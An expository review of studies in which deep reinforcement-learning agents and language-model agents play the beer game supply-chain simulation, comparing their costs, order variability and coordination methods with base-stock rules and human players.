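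If the weight on teammates' costs is too small, the agent minimises its own cost, and if it is too large, the agent lowers its teammates' costs at its own expense, even when the team gains nothing. For example, if holding a case costs the same everywhere, a retailer with a weight of 40 could appear to save money by taking beer it doesn't need from the wholesaler, although the team would still pay the same to store it. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues found no rule for setting the weight and chose it by trial.

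Corrections of this kind are called reward shaping. A later paper, *The beer game bullwhip effect mitigation* (Rozhkov, Alyamovskaya and Zakhodiakin, 2025), applies reward shaping to a four-stage chain based on the beer game with random demand, and reports significantly better ordering.

### With teammates who play well

In the simplest version, demand is 0, 1 or 2 cases a week, holding a case costs 2, and only the retailer pays for backlog. The agent orders the amount requested from it, plus or minus up to 2 cases, while the other three stages keep to their base-stock targets. After 60,000 training games, the team's cost was on average 2.31 per cent higher than that of four base-stock players.

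A learning wholesaler reached that level in stages. At first it stocked far too much and caused shortages upstream. After 1,000 games it had learned to hold less, and after 2,000 to stay in backlog, which cost it nothing. By about 45,000 games, it was also keeping the team's total cost low. This order fits the design of the feedback, which ties the agent's own costs, but not its teammates', to particular weeks.

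In three harder versions, demands are larger, the agent has more possible adjustments, and it must order before it sees the week's shipment. With base-stock teammates, the average gap to the benchmark was 12.58 per cent when demand was uniform between 0 and 8, and 5.80 per cent when it was normal with a mean of 10. In both versions, the gap was smallest when the agent played the factory and largest when it played the wholesaler.

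The table gives the percentage change in the team's cost when a learning agent replaces a base-stock player. A minus sign means the learning agent did better.

| Teammates | Demand | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-stock | Uniform | +13.2 | +20.2 | +13.1 | +3.9 | +12.6 |
| Base-stock | Normal | +5.2 | +11.3 | +5.0 | +1.7 | +5.8 |
| Base-stock | Classic | +45.9 | +36.9 | +96.4 | −13.1 | +41.5 |
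| Sterman formula | Uniform | −23.5 | −38.1 | −24.0 | −11.1 | −24.2 |
| Sterman formula | Normal | −6.4 | −29.1 | −38.7 | −9.8 | −21.0 |
| Sterman formula | Classic | −71.4 | −65.1 | −81.0 | −20.8 | −59.6 |
| Random | Uniform | +11.1 | +3.5 | +7.3 | +3.2 | +6.3 |
| Random | Normal | −54.1 | −22.2 | −10.2 | −7.0 | −23.4 |
| Random | Classic | −22.8 | −1.7 | −3.0 | −0.4 | −7.0 |

The 41.5 per cent gap for classic demand is small in absolute terms, because the benchmark cost is only 0.34 and the learning agents averaged 0.49. The learning agent beat the benchmark when it played the factory, which is possible because a fixed target is not the best policy when demand steps up at a known time.

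These percentages are safer to use than the costs behind them. For base-stock teammates, Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues list costs of around 800 to 960 with uniform and normal demand, which must be totals for a whole game, but costs below 1 with classic demand. For Sterman and random teammates, all the costs look weekly. Dividing the totals by the 100 weeks of a test game doesn't make them comparable. Under normal demand, a team of four base-stock players would then cost 8.4 a week, but a team with a learning wholesaler and three error-prone players is listed at 7.1. Three bad players and one learner should not beat four good players, so the figures probably come from different game lengths or ways of averaging.

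### With teammates who order like people

In the main test, the agent's simulated teammates follow the Sterman formula. Each week they correct half of any gap in their stock and a fifth of any gap in their supply line, so they give beer on order 40 per cent of the weight of beer in stock. They are slightly better than Sterman's average player at accounting for beer they have ordered, but they react to gaps about twice as strongly.

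In the simplest version of the game, a team of four such players has a weekly cost of 45.13, against 2.07 for four base-stock players. Replacing one of them with a base-stock player lowers the team's cost to between 31.52 and 36.52, with nearly all of the saving at the replaced stage. A learning agent can do considerably better, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the weekly cost with a base-stock player as the replacement, followed by the cost with a learning agent.

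| Stage replaced | Teammates downstream | Teammates upstream | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | – | 34.63 → 34.25 | 36.52 → 35.14 |
| Wholesaler | 9.99 → 1.74 | 23.14 → 23.98 | 33.27 → 25.72 |
| Distributor | 20.56 → 5.71 | 12.35 → 12.53 | 33.04 → 18.25 |
| Factory | 31.45 → 6.64 | – | 31.52 → 6.64 |

The agent lowers the costs of teammates downstream and does almost nothing for those upstream. A learning retailer cuts the team's costs by 4 per cent, and a learning factory cuts them by 79 per cent. The factory can stop its teammates from overstocking because all the beer in the chain has to come through it, whereas the retailer can only send sensible orders to its suppliers.

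The factory does this by falling behind on its orders. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues note that the learning factory exploits the fact that stages above the retailer pay nothing for backlog. The Sterman formula explains why that works. In this version each simulated player aims for 1 case in stock and 4 on order. If customers buy exactly 1 case a week and the factory always owes the distributor $k$ cases, the distributor has $4 + k$ cases on order. Its orders settle at 1 case a week only when the two corrections cancel out:

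$$0.5\,(I - 1) + 0.2\,k = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I = 1 - 0.4\,k.$$

When the factory has a backlog of 10 cases, the distributor's inventory level is −3, meaning it owes the wholesaler 3 cases. This puts the wholesaler at −0.2 and the retailer at 0.92. Customers still get their beer, and the only cost is 1.84 a week for the retailer's stock. Without the factory's backlog, the three teammates would each hold 1 case and pay a total of 6 a week.

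In actual play of this version, random demand makes the teammates' stocks fluctuate. The base-stock factory, with its target of zero, is already about 4 cases behind on its orders on average, and its teammates still pay 31.45.

If every stage pays for backlog, this trick raises the team's cost. At the standard 50 cents for a case held and a dollar for a case owed, the team would pay 13.66 a week with the same 10-case backlog and 1.50 without it. The first table shows the same reversal. With uniform and classic demand, where all four stages pay for backlog, the learning agent helps least at the factory. It also helps little there with normal demand, although upstream backlog is free in that version. A case owed to customers then costs 10, while a case held upstream costs at most 0.75, so starving the chain of stock risks costing far more than it saves.

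The 79 per cent saving therefore applies to one set of costs, but a learning agent beat the base-stock player in all sixteen comparisons with Sterman teammates, usually by more than 20 per cent.

The savings of up to 81 per cent under classic demand should be treated with more caution, because demand follows the same path in every game and the Sterman formula contains no randomness. If the starting stocks are also fixed, the agent is tested on the same game it trained on. It could then learn when the step in demand comes, whereas Sterman's players faced that step once, without warning.

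### With teammates who order at random

Random teammates add a random adjustment to each order they receive and never correct their mistakes. With normal demand, where the adjustment lies between −5 and 5, a random teammate's inventory position typically drifts by about 32 cases over 100 weeks, or more than three weeks of sales.

Across the three kinds of demand, the learning agent did about 8 per cent better than a base-stock player, but it did worse in all four seats when demand was uniform. After the opening weeks, the agent could have matched a base-stock player by always choosing an adjustment of zero, so those worse results are failures of training.

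The gains are smaller and less regular here than with Sterman teammates, probably because a player who follows a formula reacts the same way every time and an agent can learn what to expect. The agent can't predict next week's random adjustment, so it can only prepare for trouble in general. The exception is the retailer with normal demand, which cut the team's cost by 54 per cent. The base-stock policy it was compared with kept a stock target suited to a well-run supplier, although running out costs the retailer 10 a case.

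In these comparisons, the base-stock player always keeps the targets that suit sensible teammates. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues didn't search for the best fixed target against each kind of teammate, so some of the agent's advantage may come from having learned a better target, which a far simpler search could also find.

### Reusing a trained network

Changing the stage, the costs or the list of adjustments requires training a new network, and training the first one takes a lot of computation. Oroojlooy describes deep Q-networks as "very sensitive to the hyper-parameters", the settings that designers choose before training, such as the feedback weight. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained 140 networks to find good settings for the four stages in the simplest version, using about 329 days of processor time.

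Transfer learning reduces the amount of training needed. The designers copy a trained network to another stage, freeze its first one, two or three hidden layers, and train the rest at a low learning rate. The early layers should hold knowledge useful anywhere in the chain, while the later ones are more specific to a stage. The designers keep the best combination of source stage and number of frozen layers.

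| What changes from the original | Average gap to base-stock (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (full search for settings) | 2.31 |
| Stage | 6.06 |
| Stage and costs | 6.16 |
| Stage and number of adjustments | 10.66 |
| Stage, costs and number of adjustments | 12.58 |
| All of these and demand | 17.41 |

The method took about 19 days of processor time instead of 329, roughly a 17-fold reduction. Most of the saving comes from training 12 networks instead of 140, since a single transferred network took only about a third less time than one trained from scratch. The saving therefore depends on skipping the search for settings, which leaves a larger gap. With normal demand, the gap was 17.41 per cent for the transferred networks and 4.76 per cent after a full search.

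Freezing one or two layers worked much better than freezing all three. Networks from neighbouring stages generally transferred well, as did the retailer's, but no other stage's network gave the wholesaler a good policy. At the distributor, the transferred network had lower costs than the one trained from scratch, which suggests that the original search had not found the best network.

Transfer also worked with bad teammates. Networks trained alongside base-stock players in the simplest game later beat a base-stock player by 38 per cent in a game with Sterman teammates and normal demand. With random teammates, they only matched the base-stock player.

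### What the extra layers contribute

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting the Veil*, used the beer game to study why deep networks help in Q-learning. They argue that the reason lies in the shape of Q-functions, which comes from the rewards. In many problems, the rewards are constant or smooth within separate regions and zero over most of the state space. They prove that adding one hidden layer to a shallow network lets it approximate such piecewise constant functions as closely as desired, without needing many more weights. They reject the common view that deep networks help mainly because bigger networks can represent more functions, since a network that can represent almost anything also fits the noise in its data.

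The beer game's standard cost fits only half of that description. It is smooth in pieces, because it consists of two straight lines that meet at an inventory level of zero. But it is zero only at that point, not over most of the state space.

In the beer-game experiments, deeper networks brought no real improvement when the reward was badly specified, and they needed plenty of data to show an advantage. The first finding fits the case of the selfish wholesaler, which would still order nothing if its network were larger.

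The theory gives no useful estimate of how much data is enough. The error bound multiplies estimation errors by a factor that grows with the number of weeks between an order and its consequences. If the agent tries 17 adjustments equally often, this factor grows 51-fold with each additional week and reaches $51^{35}$, or about $10^{60}$, over a 36-week game.

### Would it work with real teammates?

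The journal version adds tests with real demand data, where the agent is called SRDQN. The tests cover six product categories from two datasets, with the agent in each of the four seats, giving 24 comparisons for each kind of teammate. With base-stock teammates, the agent was significantly worse than a base-stock player in 12 cases and not significantly different in the other 12. With Sterman teammates, it was better in most cases. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues also report that a trained agent still performs well when the cost coefficients change. These results make it less likely that the agent's success depends on artificial demand, but its teammates still followed formulas.

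Training with real partners would be impractical. If training games lasted 100 weeks, as the test games did, 60,000 of them would amount to about 115,000 years of trading. A company would need a simulator of its partners, and the agent would learn any mistakes in the simulator. The agent has also been used in an online beer game, where more than 4,000 people have played more than 17,000 games, but those figures don't show whether it lowered their costs.

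The simulated teammates are also more predictable than people. All three use the same settings, and none of them varies from week to week or panics.

This matters most for the best result in the simplest game, in which a factory keeps its teammates short of beer. Players who follow the formula accept the delay and hold less stock. But some people in Croson and colleagues' constant-demand experiments raised their targets instead. A distributor who did this might order more and more from a factory that was always behind, and the factory would not have been trained to respond.

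## What happens when all four stages learn together?

Four agents trained together can run a four-stage chain almost as well as one program that sees and controls everything, even though each agent acts only on its own stage's information. Performance falls sharply unless each agent's reward during training depends on the whole chain's result. Most of the evidence comes from chains that resemble the beer game but have different delays and costs, so it is hard to tell how close such teams come to the best possible play.

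### Training together, playing apart

Most researchers use centralised training with decentralised execution. They train the agents in a simulator, where a program can read all four stages' stock, backlog and orders, but each agent's policy takes only its own stage's information as input. After training, each stage can therefore use its policy without breaking the game's ban on communication.

The extra information usually goes to a critic. In an actor-critic method, an actor chooses the orders and a critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The stage doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use information that the actor isn't allowed to use.

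Suppose the retailer places a sensible order in week 16 and still runs short in week 20 because the wholesaler had nothing to ship. A critic given only the retailer's records predicts a normal week, so it attributes the shortage to the retailer's order. A critic given the whole chain's records already predicts the shortage in week 16, because the wholesaler is running out, so it attributes little of the shortage to that order.

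More information can also make the learned policies worse. *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control* (Kotecha and del Rio Chanona, 2024) warns that joining every stage's data into one long input can overload the critic. The agents may then learn policies that work in the training games but fail in others.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Nearly all the agents in these experiments learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A PPO policy assigns a probability to each possible order, so an agent tries different orders in similar situations. Training repeats four steps.

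1. The agents play a batch of games with their current policies.
2. For each order, the program compares what followed with what the critic expected. The difference is the order's advantage, $A$, which is positive if things went better than expected.
3. The program makes orders with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but only by a limited amount.
4. It updates the critic, discards the games and starts again.

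The limit in step 3 gives the method its name. Let $u$ be the new probability of an order divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl\{\,u\,A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\,\bigr\},$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. If a policy orders 8 cases with probability 10 per cent and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the agent gains nothing in that round by raising the probability above 12 per cent. Large changes are risky because the games came from the old policy and reveal little about play under a very different one.

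Beer arrives weeks after the order, so the advantage has to include surprises from later weeks as well as the current one. With the settings Mousa and colleagues chose for their independent learners, a surprise four weeks after an order has 78 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A surprise after 15 weeks, the longest normal wait in the beer game, still has 40 per cent.

### Changing four policies at once

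The multi-agent versions of PPO differ in what the critic sees and in when the policies change.

| Method | What the critic sees | How the policies change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO (IPPO) | One stage | All at once |
| IPPO with a shared network | One stage | One network serves all four stages |
| Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) | The whole chain | All at once |
| Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) | The whole chain | One stage after another |

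Changing all the policies at once can raise a team's costs even when each change alone would lower them. Suppose customers buy 8 cases a week, only the retailer pays for backlog, and the retailer's stock target is 36 when it needs 32. The 4 spare cases cost the team 2 dollars a week. The retailer can eliminate this cost by lowering its target to 32. The wholesaler can also eliminate it by lowering its own target from 32 to 28, because it will then always owe the retailer 4 cases. If both agents learn from the same games and change together, the retailer ends up 4 cases short, which costs 4 dollars a week.

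*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces HAPPO, which is designed to avoid this. In each round of training, the agents update their policies one at a time, and each allows for the changes that earlier agents have just made. In the example, once the retailer has lowered its target, the wholesaler has no reason to lower its own.

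The program makes this allowance without playing new games. When it updates the wholesaler, it multiplies each advantage by the retailer's ratio $u$ for the order the retailer placed that week. If the retailer has just become less likely to place that order, the week counts for less. The fourth agent's advantages are multiplied by three such ratios. If each ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, their product can range from 0.51 to 1.73. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) identifies this product as a weakness of HAPPO, because it quickly becomes noisy for agents updated late in the sequence. The problem should be milder with four stages than with a long chain.

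Kuba and colleagues prove that an idealised version of taking turns never lowers the team's expected reward. HAPPO approximates that version with neural networks and a limited number of games, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

Even the idealised version can fail to reach the best policy. Suppose the distributor and the factory have both run out of beer, and the distributor orders none while the factory brews none. If only the factory starts brewing, the beer piles up because the distributor doesn't order it. If only the distributor starts ordering, the factory has nothing to send. Neither agent can help the team by changing its policy alone, so changing one policy at a time may never restart the chain.

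A shared network raises a different problem, because the stages may need different policies. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team scores only if the first half of the agents all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. Four agents with separate policies can score every time, but if they share a policy, they can do no better than choose at random and score one time in eight. Mousa and colleagues avoid this by giving their shared network a label for each stage, which lets it learn a different policy for each.

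### Learning teams on a four-stage chain

Mousa and colleagues trained IPPO, IPPO with a shared network, and MAPPO on a four-stage chain modelled on the beer game. Their agents maximise profit, so the results are profits, not beer-game costs. Each stage buys at one price, sells at a higher one, and pays for stock and backlog. Customers buy 5 units a week on average, goods take one to three weeks to arrive, and orders reach suppliers immediately. No stage can order or store more than 30 units.

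They compared the agents with two other methods. One is a single PPO controller that sees every stage and places all four orders. The other is distributed optimisation, in which each stage plans its orders for the rest of the game and exchanges proposals with its neighbours until they agree. The stages carry out the first week of the plan and then plan again. The table shows average profit over 200 test games of 30 weeks, as a share of what a planner who knew all future demand would earn. In the branching chain, one stage supplies two others.

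| Method | Profit, serial chain | Share of perfect foresight, serial (%) | Share of perfect foresight, branching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 619 | 100 | 100 |
| One controller for all stages | 477 | 77 | 77 |
| MAPPO | 463 | 75 | 70 |
| IPPO | 444 | 72 | 69 |
| IPPO with a shared network | 439 | 71 | 61 |
| Distributed optimisation | 417 | 67 | 81 |

MAPPO came within 3 per cent of the single controller on the four-stage serial chain, although its agents saw only their own stages during play. The single controller's advantage depended partly on the chain being short. MAPPO did better than the controller on an eight-stage chain, but Mousa and colleagues had tuned both on four stages and didn't retune them.

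Distributed optimisation is a relatively weak rival on the serial chain, despite weekly communication, because it plans for exactly average demand in every future week, which gives it no reason to keep safety stock. Its backlog was about twice MAPPO's. Planners can do better by preparing for many possible demand paths. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) compared many ordering methods under common rules. A planner of this kind that knew the demand distribution beat every learned controller, though it took much longer to compute each order.

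### Random demand and random deliveries

Mousa and colleagues then made the serial chain less predictable. In one set of tests, a week's demand could randomly double or fall to zero. MAPPO and IPPO still earned more than distributed optimisation, although their profits fell further. The shared network's profit fell much more than that of MAPPO or IPPO.

Random delivery times hurt the planner far more than the agents. The planner uses a fixed lead time in its plans, so its profit dropped steeply when deliveries were late. The agents were better protected because they had trained with late deliveries and held more stock.

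Agents trained with steady demand and fixed lead times performed much worse when Mousa and colleagues tested them with disturbances, and their performance fell more than the single controller's. A decentralised factory agent sees a jump in demand only through its customers' orders, whereas the single controller sees it at once. After retraining with disturbances, the agents performed nearly as well as the controller. A team of agents that will face an unexpected step in demand, like the players in Sterman's games, may therefore need to train on many such steps.

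### Should an agent minimise its own cost or the team's?

All of those tests used a shared reward, the stages' average profit. When Mousa and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own stage's profit, training became unstable and the chain earned much less. IPPO's profit fell the most, but MAPPO's also fell heavily on the serial chain, even though its critics had information from every stage. Full information can help a critic estimate an agent's earnings more accurately, but it doesn't give an agent rewarded only for its own profit any reason to help its customers.

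The best reward may combine each agent's own costs with the whole system's. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Echelon Inventory Management*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained HAPPO agents on a serial chain and on a supply network. Total costs were lower when each agent minimised such a combination than when it minimised the system's costs alone. Liu and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since the goal is to reduce the system's total cost.

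A likely explanation is that an agent's own costs are a clearer signal of whether its orders were good than the team's total cost. If the four stages' weekly costs vary independently and by the same amount, three quarters of the variance in the team's total comes from the agent's teammates. If the agent counts its own costs in full and its teammates' at half, their share of the variance in this weighted total falls to 43 per cent. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues made a similar compromise with the feedback weight they gave their single learner.

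A mixed reward gives the agent a clearer signal but trains it toward a slightly wrong goal. Suppose only the retailer pays for backlog, and each week one more case at the wholesaler either saves the retailer a dollar or goes unused and costs 50 cents to hold. The team gains from the extra case if the retailer needs it more than one week in three. A wholesaler that counts the retailer's costs at half their value will keep the case only if the retailer needs it more than one week in two. A mixed reward should therefore help most when training is short or noisy, and could do harm if the agents had unlimited practice.

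In Liu and colleagues' experiments, HAPPO also had lower total costs than single-agent deep reinforcement learning and standard ordering rules, on both the serial chain and the network. It produced a smaller bullwhip effect than single-agent learners that shared no information. This doesn't contradict the success of Mousa and colleagues' single controller, which had information from the entire chain, because the single-agent methods in the two studies used very different amounts of information.

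Liu and colleagues' agents achieved the smaller bullwhip effect by sharing information only during training, whereas Croson and Donohue's human players needed to see one another's stock every week to get a similar benefit. If each agent has learned how its teammates tend to order, it should be less likely to mistake an ordinary change in orders for a lasting change in demand.

### Rewarding steady orders

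Rozhkov and colleagues target the bullwhip effect more directly by including both cost and a measure of how much orders vary in their agent's reward. They train the agent with recurrent PPO on their version of the beer game.

The trained policy outperformed order-up-to rules, which include the base-stock policy, and reduced the bullwhip effect by keeping orders within a narrower range. The bullwhip effect shrank even when only one stage used the algorithm, which implies that several stages used it in other tests. Those stages may not have learned together, however, because designers can train one policy and copy it to several stages. The result is therefore better evidence about PPO as an ordering method than about joint learning.

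The smaller swings are also partly due to the reward, which penalises variance. An agent could minimise that penalty by ordering the same amount every week, whatever happened to its stock. The lower cost is more informative, but it depends on how well the designers set the targets for the competing rules, since the best fixed targets can be impossible to beat.

### Graph networks and longer turns

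Kotecha and del Rio Chanona change both the critic's input and what the agents decide. During training, a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between stages, summarises the chain. It averages the stages' summaries, so the critic's input doesn't grow with the number of stages. The researchers also add random noise to the critic's estimates to keep the agents from fitting the training games too closely.

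Each of their agents sets the two numbers in a standard stock rule, such as the reorder level and the order-up-to level, rather than choosing order quantities directly. It can change these numbers every week. A manager can read and check such a rule more easily than a network's raw orders. The rule also starts the agent closer to a good policy in a game like the beer game, where a good policy needs little more than the right target.

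The graph network itself probably matters less in the beer game, because it should help most when stages have several suppliers or customers, and here each stage has one of each. Barati and Hu tested a PPO controller with a graph network and found it highly competitive on a branching supply network but less robust on a serial chain. Their controller ran all the stages centrally, so the test concerns the graph network's design, not coordination between agents.

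*Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegner, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also trains agents in turn, but on a larger scale than HAPPO. It trains one agent while the others keep their policies, then moves on to the next, which turns a hard multi-agent problem into a series of ordinary single-agent ones. This method consistently beat a base-stock heuristic across 13 supply chains of varying complexity. The heuristic only approximates the best targets in the more complicated networks, so the results don't show that the agents would beat the best targets on a simple serial chain.

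### Paying a stage to cooperate

A simulator can give every agent the team's reward, but separate companies keep their own profits. The companies could instead pay each other for the effects of their decisions. *No-Regret Learning in Two-Echelon Supply Chain with Unknown Demand Distribution* (2022) applies this idea to a two-stage serial chain in which both stages must learn their stock targets without knowing the demand distribution.

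The contract builds on Cachon and Zipkin's work. The supplier pays the retailer a set amount for every unit it fails to deliver on time, and if that amount is right, the target that is best for each firm is also best for the chain. The retailer's cost is a bowl-shaped function of its target, so the retailer can approach the lowest cost through small adjustments. These agents have an easier task than beer-game agents because they only have to find the right target for a rule that already has the right form.

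*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) puts a price on each change of plan instead of on shortages. A retailer and a supplier agree on orders that take both firms' costs into account, and the payment between them depends on how much more the agreed plan costs the retailer than its ideal orders would. The beer game has three such links between stages, and a payment at one link would change what its two firms want at the others.

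A learning program can also set the payments. In *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024) add a manager agent that sees the whole system and offers three factories a bonus for each part they buy from a given supplier. One supplier is cheap but has little capacity, and the other is expensive with plenty. Without the manager, the factories overloaded the cheap supplier and delivered late. With it, they bought more from the expensive one, and their average reward before bonuses rose from 0.505 to 0.617. The bonuses themselves were small, adding only about 0.008.

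The factories in that experiment compete for scarce parts, which never happens in the beer game. A beer-game manager would have to reward a wholesaler for holding stock that might help the retailer weeks later, and that effect is harder to value. Akatsuka and colleagues also caution that their factories are simple learners. More sophisticated firms might learn to exploit the manager.

### Which part of the training makes the difference?

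Sharing the reward has the clearest effect, since Mousa and colleagues' teams did much worse without it. It also makes the term "independent" learning less clear. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) defines IPPO agents as learning from local observations and local rewards. But Mousa and colleagues' IPPO agents learned from the whole chain's profit, so they had some central information.

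The evidence for a central critic is weaker. MAPPO earned 4 per cent more than IPPO in the main test on the serial chain. But Mousa and colleagues had also compared the two on this chain when choosing the agents' inputs. With the inputs they chose, IPPO earned 450 and MAPPO 437. Each average covers 1,000 games and has a standard error of about 2, so chance differences in demand can't explain the reversal. The results must vary between training runs, and it would take many runs of each method to show which is better.

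Liu and colleagues conclude that sharing information and coordinating the agents' updates during training are both essential, and that sharing information matters more. This fits the theory, because updating the agents in turn only prevents them from undoing each other's improvements, whereas shared information helps them find improvements.

It is harder to judge how far MAPPO is from the optimum. It earned 156 less than a planner with perfect foresight, but no real player knows future demand. If every stage in Mousa and colleagues' chain kept its best fixed target and its supplier always delivered on time, then by the single-stage formula, stock and backlog would cost the whole chain about 5 a week, or roughly 150 over a game. Uncertainty about demand could therefore account for most of the gap, and the agents may be close to the best achievable play. Comparing them with a base-stock team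 on the same chain would be fairer. Chen and Samroengraja's version of the beer game would allow an even better comparison, because its best targets are known and four trained agents could play it without sharing any information.

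## Do language-model agents repeat human ordering mistakes?

Language models that have never practised the beer game can produce order swings much like those of student teams, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions. Four recent models kept their orders steadier than customer demand. Even when a model's average results resemble those of people, there is little evidence that it makes mistakes for the same reasons they do.

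### From a prompt to an order

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. These experiments use it without further training on the game's costs. Each week the simulator describes a stage's situation in a prompt, the model writes a reply, and a short program extracts the order from it. A PPO agent needs many practice games before it orders well, whereas a language model can start from the written rules, as a person does. Its training text may also include descriptions of the beer game, so the prompts in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) never mention the game.

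In their version, each period is a day, and the distributor is an importer who buys from an overseas factory. The importer's prompt gives the delays, the costs, the distribution of customer demand and the goal, which is the lowest total cost for all four companies. It then lists the day's figures (for example, the importer has received 4 units, has a new order for 4, holds 12 in stock, owes none and has 12 on order), followed by a line for each earlier day. The model must reply with a whole number and a one-sentence reason. In 11 of its 6,640 replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave a second, lower order, and the simulator used the first.

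Because the prompt states the supply line every day, a model that neglects it must be giving the number too little weight rather than losing track of past orders.

### Croson and Donohue's experiment with eleven models

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran both of Croson and Donohue's treatments, one where players see only their own stock and one where they see everyone's. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, three sizes of Llama and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each model played all four roles in 11 teams per treatment, and each game lasted 48 simulated weeks.

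The paper counts a model as reproducing the human effect if sharing information reduces the variance of orders with a p-value below 0.01. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini met this standard. One passage also includes Llama 3.3 70B, but the paper's tests show no such effect for that model at any stage of the supply chain.

Croson and Donohue's result with students had a p-value of 0.028, so it would not have met the 1 per cent threshold. A model that misses the threshold may therefore still resemble people. But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B clearly showed the opposite effect, with orders varying more at all four stages when the agents could see everyone's stock.

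The stages that improved also differed. Students benefited mainly at the distributor and the factory. With GPT-4, sharing made orders steadier at the retailer and the wholesaler, but orders at the distributor and the factory had large spikes. GPT-4o mini improved at every stage, including the retailer, where students had hardly changed. So even a model that reproduces the overall effect may not reproduce the behaviour behind it.

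The two treatments also differed slightly from the originals. Students saw a chart of inventory levels, while the models received each stage's inventory position, which includes beer on order.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the full distributions of model and human orders using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the orders in one set would have to change to match the other. When players saw only their own stock, the distance was between 7 and 8.5 for most models, in a game where customers buy an average of 4 cases a week. For Llama 3.3 70B, more than 70 per cent of the distance came from a difference in spread rather than in the average order.

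Adding randomness can narrow this gap. Raising a model's temperature makes it choose less likely words more often. At the highest temperature tested, the distance for Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 8.0 to 5.3 without sharing, but rose from 9.2 to 135 with it. A model can therefore come closer to the human spread by ordering more erratically, without any of the reasons people had for their large orders.

### Teams with stronger and weaker models

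Jiang and colleagues' *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* compared two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Reasoning models have had extra training in working through problems before they answer. Each team played 32 games of 20 weeks, and customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8. The table also includes results for the students from the two universities that repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment.

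| Four players of one kind | Team cost, own stock visible | Team cost, all stock visible | Median order variance, own stock visible | Median order variance, all stock visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Students, Texas-Dallas | – | – | 20.5 | 17.6 |
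| Students, Wisconsin-Madison | – | – | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The two ordinary models have medians close to those of the Texas-Dallas students, but very different means. Without sharing, the mean variance was 39 for DeepSeek-V3 and 8,434 for the students, because a few students placed enormous orders. These models can stand in for a typical player, but not for the minority who panic and cause most of the variance.

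The costs are easier to judge against a team that passes on the orders it receives. If the pipeline starts with the usual 4 cases in every place, each stage of that team holds 12 cases on average and almost never runs short. The team pays about 24 dollars a week, or 480 over the game. Without sharing, DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched that cost and the other three models did worse. With sharing, both reasoning models did better.

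Orders became more variable up the chain in all four teams, by 74 per cent for the two GPT models, 80 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 82 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Jiang and colleagues don't make clear whether this is the increase at each link or over the whole chain. An increase of 80 per cent at each of three links would make the factory's orders 5.8 times as variable as the retailer's, close to the 5.4 times found among Croson and Donohue's students. If 80 per cent is the increase over the whole chain, the effect would be far smaller than it was among the students.

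Jiang and colleagues then put one reasoning model in a team with three ordinary ones. When it played wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own cost but raised the team's total cost above that of four ordinary models. They call this behaviour self-interested and compare it to human bias. But each stage in their game is told to minimise its own cost, so the reasoning model was only following its instructions.

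When the agents could see everyone's stock, the problem went away. However, their prompt in that condition also included an instruction to make "globally optimal decisions". Information and goal changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A third condition with the team goal but no shared information would separate their effects. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter account of the same experiment, with the same figures, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

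### Sharing between two neighbours

Companies may be willing to share stock figures with one partner but not with the whole chain. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, tested such partial sharing with DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared no sharing, full sharing, and sharing between just one pair: retailer and wholesaler, wholesaler and distributor, or distributor and factory. Every form of sharing significantly reduced the variance of orders, and they describe the benefits of partial sharing as comparable to those of full sharing. They report no costs and no test of whether the benefits are equal.

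DeepSeek-V3.1 had the steadiest orders under all five arrangements, followed by Qwen and then Llama. When DeepSeek or Qwen agents replaced the two information-sharing agents in a team of four Llama agents, the variance came close to that of an all-Qwen team. This result is more encouraging for mixed teams than the one with a single reasoning model, but here the two stronger agents could also see each other's stock.

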